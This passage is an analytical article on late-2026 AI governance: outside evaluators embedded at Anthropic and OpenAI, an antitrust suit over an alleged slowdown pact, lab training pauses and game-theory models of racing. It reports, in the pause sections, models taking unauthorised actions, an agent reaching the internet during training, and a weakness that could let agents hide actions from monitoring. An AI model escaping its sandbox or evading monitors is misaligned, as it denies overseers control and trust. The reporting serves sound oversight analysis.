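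Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

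OpenAI took longer. In early October it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and outsiders cannot tell who is right. CNBC also reports that OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

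On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table sets them beside METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Six researchers with access close to an employee's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
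| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Test results, monitoring records and saved versions of the model from that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

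The four evaluators are serious organisations with real work to do, and no law required OpenAI to let them in. But the access falls well short of what Altman promised, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessments are short, and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and may talk only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had asked for a broader study of misbehaviour than it got.

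The rules on publication differ too. OpenAI can't censor Apollo's reports just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs might well decide not to mention the warning.

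All three dismissed researchers called the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a grievance against the company, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew what evaluators need to see. Balesni recalled watching auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised access like an employee's. In OpenAI's defence, the company called these agreements a first phase, and Anthropic also concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. By December 2026 OpenAI had partly matched Anthropic by accepting a smaller burden of the same kind.

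### The accord as a cheaper way to follow

The White House accord of 29 September gave the other labs an easier way to respond. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC reports. A company could meet that wording with an auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company chooses to provide. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta signed, but none is known to have promised evaluators the access that Anthropic gave METR.

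Amodei's proposal probably influenced the accord, since Trump backed outside evaluators less than three weeks after the essay appeared. If so, the idea of outside evaluators spread much as scaling policies did in 2023 and 2024, with rivals agreeing to a looser version of what one company had accepted. Google and SpaceXAI copied the form of that commitment at most, and they did so jointly with their competitors and the president rather than in response to Anthropic alone.

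The accord also makes OpenAI's conduct harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said it was carrying out its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Thezvi took the omission as a sign that the company was quietly replacing a strong promise with a weak one. OpenAI may instead have preferred to credit an agreement with the White House rather than a competitor's essay.

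### Did the labs release fewer models?

Three of the four labs whose leaders had agreed on 12 September that progress should slow kept releasing models throughout the autumn. The table lists their main releases up to the end of November. It leaves out SpaceXAI, so it doesn't show whether Musk's company slowed down.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release | Days since the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 |
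| Soon after 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | More than 16 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access | 18 |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models | About 33 to 67 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 58 |

The companies must have trained the September models before the essay appeared, and probably most of the later ones too, so these releases do not show that the executives were insincere. Anthropic took 105 days to go from first internal use of its Mythos-class models to public release. At that pace, a model that a lab first used internally on 12 September would reach the public on 26 December. Any effect on training runs that began after the essay would show up in 2027.

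Counting releases is also a poor way to measure what Amodei proposed, which was to limit how fast models improve. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months, and each one scores 6 points higher than the last on some index of ability. If the gains fall to 4 points on the same schedule, the lab has slowed by a third, but the number of releases hasn't changed. A lab could also release nothing for six months while using ever stronger models internally to build their successors, which is the process that worried Amodei most.

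The table rules out reading the 12 September agreement as a temporary halt to new model releases. It also shows that no lab kept its customers waiting long enough for a rival to profit much. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in those weeks, but it did so because the model had faults.

Outsiders would need regular figures from inside each company to tell whether progress had slowed. METR's work at Anthropic is a start, and OpenAI later published data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text. Thezvi called this an excellent sign. But the labs had not agreed on a limit, so outsiders could not use such figures to check whether a lab had kept to one.

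### The lawsuit over the alleged agreement

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. As Huamani reports, they allege that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They claim the companies reached this agreement largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that the coordination began to form with the employees' statement in July.

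The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to hold back together, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their view, four labs could all delay their next models by three months without breaking the law if each decided to do so independently.

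American law broadly works this way, because the conspiracy rules in Section 1 of the Sherman Act apply only to agreements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who point to parallel conduct must also allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement behind it.

If the labs did agree to slow down, the agreement would be hard to defend in court. Felstead, writing in June, before anyone had sued, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output, whatever the reasons for it, and a joint pause looks a lot like one. A court that did weigh the reasons might still reject safety as a defence. In a case about professional engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic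 risks from AI more leniently, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

The plaintiffs in this case can point to four chief executives or founders who voiced the same view within nine hours. But they appear to lack any term of an agreement, since nobody publicly named a rate of progress, a date or a penalty. New models also kept arriving that autumn, which helps the defendants because it makes it hard to argue that subscribers lost out. Two of the labs made one concrete public promise, to admit evaluators, but that does not limit output.

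The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to split off the claims against it and send them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, and there is no report of a decision on whether the labs had agreed to anything.

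Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Altman answered that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). He was right about inviting evaluators, which each lab can do by itself, but he was probably wrong about setting shared limits on speed. The administration showed no interest in helping with those limits, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". The Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global. Amodei's second and third steps had therefore made little progress by the end of November, when Anthropic delayed a training run on its own.

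The law also makes it risky for a lab to match a rival's restraint openly. To stay safe in court, a lab should decide alone, give reasons based on its own models and avoid tying its pause to anyone else's. A promise to stay paused for as long as a competitor does is the clearest evidence of matching, and Anthropic set this kind of condition in June. Felstead makes a similar point about formal agreements. The commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating that make a joint pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

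He thinks a design would be somewhat easier to defend if each lab signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and trigger the pauses. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under separate arrangements, which matches part of that design. Its announced role at both companies is to investigate and report, and neither company has said that METR could order it to stop.

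## Did one lab's training pause lead others to pause?

There is no good public evidence that one company's training pause caused the other's, although the pauses came close together. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training in the summer of 2026, before Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace. OpenAI stopped again late that September, and Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

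| Lab | What it stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | July | Gradually, one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Before 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
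| Anthropic | Some riskier reinforcement learning environments | Summer | After several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 to 25 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest |

### Halts after accidents

Every pause before November followed incidents in which a company's models took unauthorised actions. The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning. In pretraining a model only learns to predict text, but in reinforcement learning it may run code and use online tools, so it can do damage during training.

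OpenAI described its summer measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). During the two-week pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather evidence that the large run would produce a well-behaved model. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on 28 August.

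OpenAI had not stopped all frontier training when *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause. Some work on its upcoming model, Astra, already met the new security requirements and continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting those requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Monitoring will continue to require extra computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses.

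OpenAI's own rules explain part of the slowdown. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This is probably the clearest public case of a lab slowing down because of its own written policy, and it did not depend on any rival's actions.

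Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI's post. It had frozen some training environments, stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Both companies probably did more than repair the immediate faults. OpenAI, for example, waited for evidence about how its models behaved, which it would not have needed just to fix a leaky test environment. The pauses therefore count at least partly as restraint, although accidents prompted them.

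### Did OpenAI's September pause last 11 days?

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further simulated attacks on the system.

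Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same end date. Counting from 20 September gives 11 days, but OpenAI may have stopped only the affected run that day. It announced the wider halt on 25 September, so that halt lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI never restarted the affected run and instead planned a new one with more measures to stop the model from straying beyond its task.

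Customers could use ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI itself decided that its defences were good enough to resume, and it admitted that future models might find other gaps. On 22 October METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

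### Could either company have been following the other?

A company can follow a rival's pause only if it learns of it in time. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended. Anthropic announced its own pause about 1 September. If that pause had lasted at least three weeks and was already over, it began by about 10 August, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could have known from a 7 August Axios report that OpenAI was pausing some internal work, but Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems that summer, which was reason enough to pause.

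OpenAI announced its September halt while it was in effect, but it resumed six days later and did not say so until 23 October. A rival trying to match the length of OpenAI's pause would have stayed paused three weeks too long.

OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic's decision to disclose its pause, since it was easier for a lab to admit that it had stopped training once another had done so and come through the press coverage. The attack on Hugging Face may have affected Anthropic more than OpenAI's pause did, since Amodei wrote in September that every lab should act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic could also have influenced OpenAI in September. Altman had agreed with Amodei about the need for a slower pace only eight days before the incident, and a narrow response would have looked bad. But OpenAI attributed the halt to a failure in its safety case, the argument it had relied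 on to show that the run was safe. That argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

### Anthropic puts off its next model

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining was unusual because, by Amodei's account, it was proactive. In his essay of 30 November, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required better alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) and security "than we had at that time". Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

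Improving security before pretraining starts makes sense because pretraining produces the most expensive part of the model. A thief who copied the weights afterward could do the cheaper remaining training elsewhere, without Anthropic's safeguards.

The delay applied only to pretraining one new generation of models. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The announcement left the company free to improve models it had already pretrained and to run smaller experiments, and it released two updated models in November. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

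Rojas reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams to safety projects, including alignment. Freedom Bunker adds that dozens had moved earlier and that the 100 were still to come. Neither account gives the size of the teams they left, so it is unclear how much capabilities research will slow down. But if the employees stay in their new jobs, the transfers will affect Anthropic's pace for longer than the six weeks.

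The essay also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, now approves a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

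### A two-week wait for new models

Amodei also announced an experimental rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human guidance. Safety and security work is exempt, so researchers can study a new model before using it to help build the next one.

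Anthropic loses little research time by waiting. Suppose a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, staff do work that would take just under 12 days with the new one, so they lose just over two days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven. The wait therefore delays research more as AI does more of the work, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

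He wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend the wait. If a model sped up research by 20 per cent, a lab would lose 10 to 15 days of work by waiting. Critics note that 90 days is a large share of any American lab's lead, but a rule that bound all American labs would leave their relative positions much the same. They could still lose ground to Chinese developers, whom American law would not bind.

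Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, because Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and the same experiment can serve both safety and performance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei did not say anyone would record which projects used the new model or publish the record. He did suggest that an embedded evaluator could judge where safety work ends, so METR could do this if Anthropic asked.

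### What the prospectus had already disclosed

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model by over a month, as Tech Trenches notes. The prospectus and the essay almost certainly describe the same delay, but their accounts differ in a few respects.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
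|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Purpose | Protecting the weights from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Presented as | A business risk | A voluntary step towards the rules Amodei wants for all labs |

The lengths are compatible. If pretraining begins on 1 January after a six-week delay, it was originally due to start on 20 November, and an earlier original date would make the delay longer than six weeks. The change in purpose is harder to assess. Anthropic may have decided after October to use the time for alignment as well, or it may have mentioned only the security work to investors because that was the main reason. Either way, the earlier document doesn't support the claim about alignment, which is the part of the story that sounds most like a sacrifice for everyone's safety. A company would have commercial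 reasons to do the security work anyway, because it protects an expensive asset from theft.

The prospectus, however, makes it more likely that the delay was real. Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of Anthropic, accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Inventing a delay and disclosing it as bad news would have been odd just before the largest share offering on record.

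Rivals could read the prospectus too, so they had from late October until January to delay a training run of their own while Anthropic's was still on hold. No earlier pause had given them as much notice.

### What rivals did in November

Google released Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its autumn models, on 18 November, too early for it to be a reply to Amodei's essay. The release came after the prospectus, but Google must have been developing the model for months. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google was therefore aware of the process that worried Amodei, but it is not publicly known to have paused any training because of it.

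OpenAI responded with proposals. In an essay on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress, and on how much better their monitoring must become before they cross each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this essay in their statement of 30 November. They published the statement hours after Amodei's essay, but Pachocki had put forward its main idea eight days earlier.

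*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes and to require safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before crossing the first threshold, a lab would have to show that it could still monitor its model. OpenAI wrote that monitoring had become harder as models grew more capable.

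OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. As a hypothetical example, labs could agree not to train any model with a perplexity below 5 on a fixed set of texts until monitors catch 19 out of 20 planted attempts at deception.

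Pachocki acknowledged that the measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Labs divide text into different units, for instance, and a model may become much better at solving problems without getting better at predicting words. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculates them from its own internal code. Still, OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing them, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

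Diario TI also points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that "the details will matter a lot". The two companies also disagree about who should decide. OpenAI would have the labs agree on standards among themselves, which could raise the antitrust problems discussed earlier. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model.

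OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's, and as of 3 December no other leading developer is publicly known to have done so. This may change, because a rival could have postponed a run without announcing it, and there was still time to act before January. OpenAI's two dated pauses of 2026, which add up to 25 days if the September pause lasted 11, can't count as matching. OpenAI paused because of its own accidents and its findings about Astra, before Anthropic had announced any delay. It could still argue that with those pauses it had already done its share.

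A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested the opposite, that Anthropic was able to delay partly because OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn. The dates are consistent with this. Anthropic made its decision before 26 October, and OpenAI did not say publicly that its training had resumed until 23 October. Anthropic may have believed that its closest rival had still not resumed training, which would have made a delay seem less likely to put it behind. However, there is no evidence that this affected the decision, and Amodei did not give it as a reason.

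### Would Anthropic have been ready in November?

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule. One hostile commenter quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that the company had missed its date and was calling the delay moral restraint. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later training as part of its normal cycle. In that case, the computers would have been busy with other work in November and December, and Anthropic would have given up little or nothing.

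Defenders replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain. These are good arguments against an outright lie, but they are weaker if the pause was real and also convenient. If a run was likely to slip by a month for technical reasons, and managers then decided to use the time for security, employees could truthfully call the delay deliberate. Only a dated plan from before the decision, and evidence that the data, code and computers were ready, would show how much Anthropic gave up. METR's researchers may be able to see such records, but they are not known to have confirmed the original date.

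Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. It published no test that outsiders could use to check whether it had met its higher standard. In his essay, Amodei warns readers not to treat self-regulation by big technology companies as enough. He meant this as an argument for legislation, but it is also an obvious objection to this arrangement. Amodei promises to stop if AI cannot be built safely, but thezvi found no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise that it had reached that point.

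The essay was lobbying as well as an announcement, and it used the delay as evidence that a lab could live with the rules Amodei proposed. Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker bill in Congress, a draft of which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt how firmly the company supports strict rules, but it has little bearing on whether the company postponed the run.

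The rise in the share price on 30 November is poor evidence of what the delay cost. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, and careful investors had already taken the delay into account because it had been in the prospectus since October. The price could have risen just as much if everyone thought the delay was expensive. Reports of the rise vary from about 7 per cent, the morning figure, to 15.9 per cent at the close, when the shares stood at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI.

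### How much is six weeks?

Amodei argues in his defence that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. If it led by one month, it would fall behind. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months or less, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

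These fractions assume that a delayed start delays the release by the same amount. Anthropic could recover some of the time by using more computers, or by preparing the run better while it waits. Security work it would have had to do later anyway doesn't add to the total delay. But a late model can also delay the one it would have helped to build.

Faster progress inside Anthropic makes each week more valuable. METR studied the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring as much progress as about 12 weeks at the earlier pace, or 8 to 18 weeks across METR's range. METR thought perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. However, Anthropic removed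 most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, so readers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

The estimate covers all of Anthropic's progress, but only one pretraining run was on hold, so the delay directly set Anthropic back by at most six weeks and probably by much less. Still, unlike any of the year's earlier pauses, this one postponed a new generation of models without an accident forcing the decision. If Anthropic extends the delay in January because its security is still inadequate, it will be less plausible that this was just an ordinary gap between training runs.

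## Why is one lab's restraint so seldom matched?

By 3 December 2026, no other leading developer had publicly matched Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. A rival can carry on without being reckless, since proceeding may be its best choice given what it expects the others to do, as a simple game shows.

### Two labs and four outcomes

Suppose two labs each decide whether to hold back a training run or proceed, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

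| | Lab B holds | Lab B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A proceeds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or proceed, and a higher payoff means a better outcome for that lab. If B holds back, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. A does better by proceeding in either case, and so does B, so they both proceed and get 1 each, even though they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such games, uses it to represent capability races.

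Real labs face this choice repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each lab holds until the other proceeds, and then proceeds for ever. Both will keep holding only if the continuation weight, *w*, is high enough. This is how much a lab values the next round compared with the current one, and it is low if the lab is impatient or expects the race to end soon. If both labs hold for ever, each gets 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A lab that proceeds first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding is at least as good if *w* is 1/3 or more.

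This assumes that the other lab notices the breach at once. If it takes four rounds to notice, the cheating lab collects 4 in each of those rounds before cooperation ends. Holding is then the better choice only if *w*⁴ is at least 1/3, so *w* must be at least about 0.76. Two labs with a weight of 0.6 would hold if each could see a breach immediately, because holding is worth 7.5 and cheating only 5.5. If a breach stayed hidden for four rounds, cheating would be worth about 9, so they would cheat.

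Matching a rival's delay in training is riskier than matching its decision to withhold a model, because the rival could resume training in secret.

A bigger prize also makes restraint harder to sustain. If proceeding alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the weight a lab puts on future payoffs must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78, for restraint to hold, even when the rival notices immediately. Labs that expect AGI soon, and expect the first company to build it to win most of the market, see a large prize and put little weight on later payoffs.

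The calculation shows when mutual restraint can last, but not how it begins. Even with a high enough weight, two labs that are already racing may keep racing, because neither gains by being the only one to stop.

### When trust is enough

Now suppose that proceeding alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a lab that races ahead loses customers, faces lawsuits or is likely to harm itself. Each lab now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds or proceeds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and *GT-HarmBench* uses it to represent the adoption of safe practices. If the rival holds with probability *p*, holding is worth 3*p* on average and proceeding is worth 1 + *p*, so holding is the better choice if *p* is above 1/2.

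A lab needs much more confidence in each rival when it has four than when it has one. Suppose restraint works only if all four rivals hold back, and each decides independently. For a 50 per cent chance that all four hold back, each must do so with a probability of about 0.84. If that probability is 0.7, which would be ample with one rival, the chance falls to 24 per cent. Real labs follow the same news and answer to some of the same regulators, so they are more likely to make the same choice than this calculation assumes, which would somewhat lower the confidence required.

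The exact thresholds depend on the invented payoffs and can't be used to estimate the odds that OpenAI or Google will pause. But for any payoffs that make a prisoner's dilemma, slower detection means labs must give more weight to future payoffs to sustain restraint. In the stag hunt, each additional independent rival makes holding back riskier.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out more generally when a company should cooperate. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. By cooperating, they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which companies can do while they compete on everything else. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

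- High trust: each company thinks the others will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: the companies gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by taking advantage of others' cooperation.
- Shared downside: the companies lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, trust alone can't make holding the better choice. Proceeding is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and holding is worth 3*p*, so a lab gains by proceeding even if it is certain its rival will hold. Assurances between labs start to help only when something such as liability, regulation or the prospect of retaliation reduces the advantage of proceeding alone.

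Askell and colleagues also thought that cooperation would be harder when the leaders are close together, because a small breach can then decide who wins. They expected single-round games to understate the prospects for cooperation, since companies that meet repeatedly can build trust. However, they warned that very rapid progress might make AI development more like a single round, which would mean a lower continuation weight in the game above.

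### Does it help to know how strong your rivals are?

Askell and colleagues recommended more openness about companies' intentions and actions to build trust. In an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), openness about capabilities can increase the danger. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which is how much they mind another team succeeding. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

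When nobody knows anyone's capability, every team chooses the same safety level. A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each of *n* teams would have won in only one case out of *n*, so the more teams there are, the less weight each gives to the extra risk. The teams settle on a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and *n*, capped at 1, which is full safety.

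The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | Half | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | Full | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, more teams, more enmity and more information all tend to raise the risk. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team, so it takes hardly any when the second team is close behind.

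This seems to contradict the repeated game, in which labs hold back only if they can see a breach quickly. But Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can reward a rival's caution or punish a breach. A team can use information about a rival's capability only to judge how hard it must race. The two results are compatible if labs can show one another what they are doing without revealing how strong their models are. That may be difficult, since the best proof that a lab is holding back is a strong model that it has not released.

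### Models from 2026

Gan estimates the effect of one lab slowing down. In his main scenario, three labs each spend half their computing power on research to make models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab cuts that research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule made all three cut as deeply, the chance would fall to 6 per cent, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would.

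The rivals slow down only because one lab's withdrawal changes their odds of winning. This effect disappears for small changes, so in the main scenario rivals don't respond at all if one lab slows down slightly. They would speed up if the prize were smaller relative to what each lab has anyway. The share of computing power that labs spend on research also rises with the number of labs, from 11 per cent with two labs to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four.

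These figures are illustrative. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. He took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Each lab in the model picks one level of research for the whole race, so it cannot slow down in response to another lab slowing down.

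*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Each chooses its speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper compares two patterns, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Two labs that agree about everything except the size of the hazard could therefore disagree about whether to slow down.

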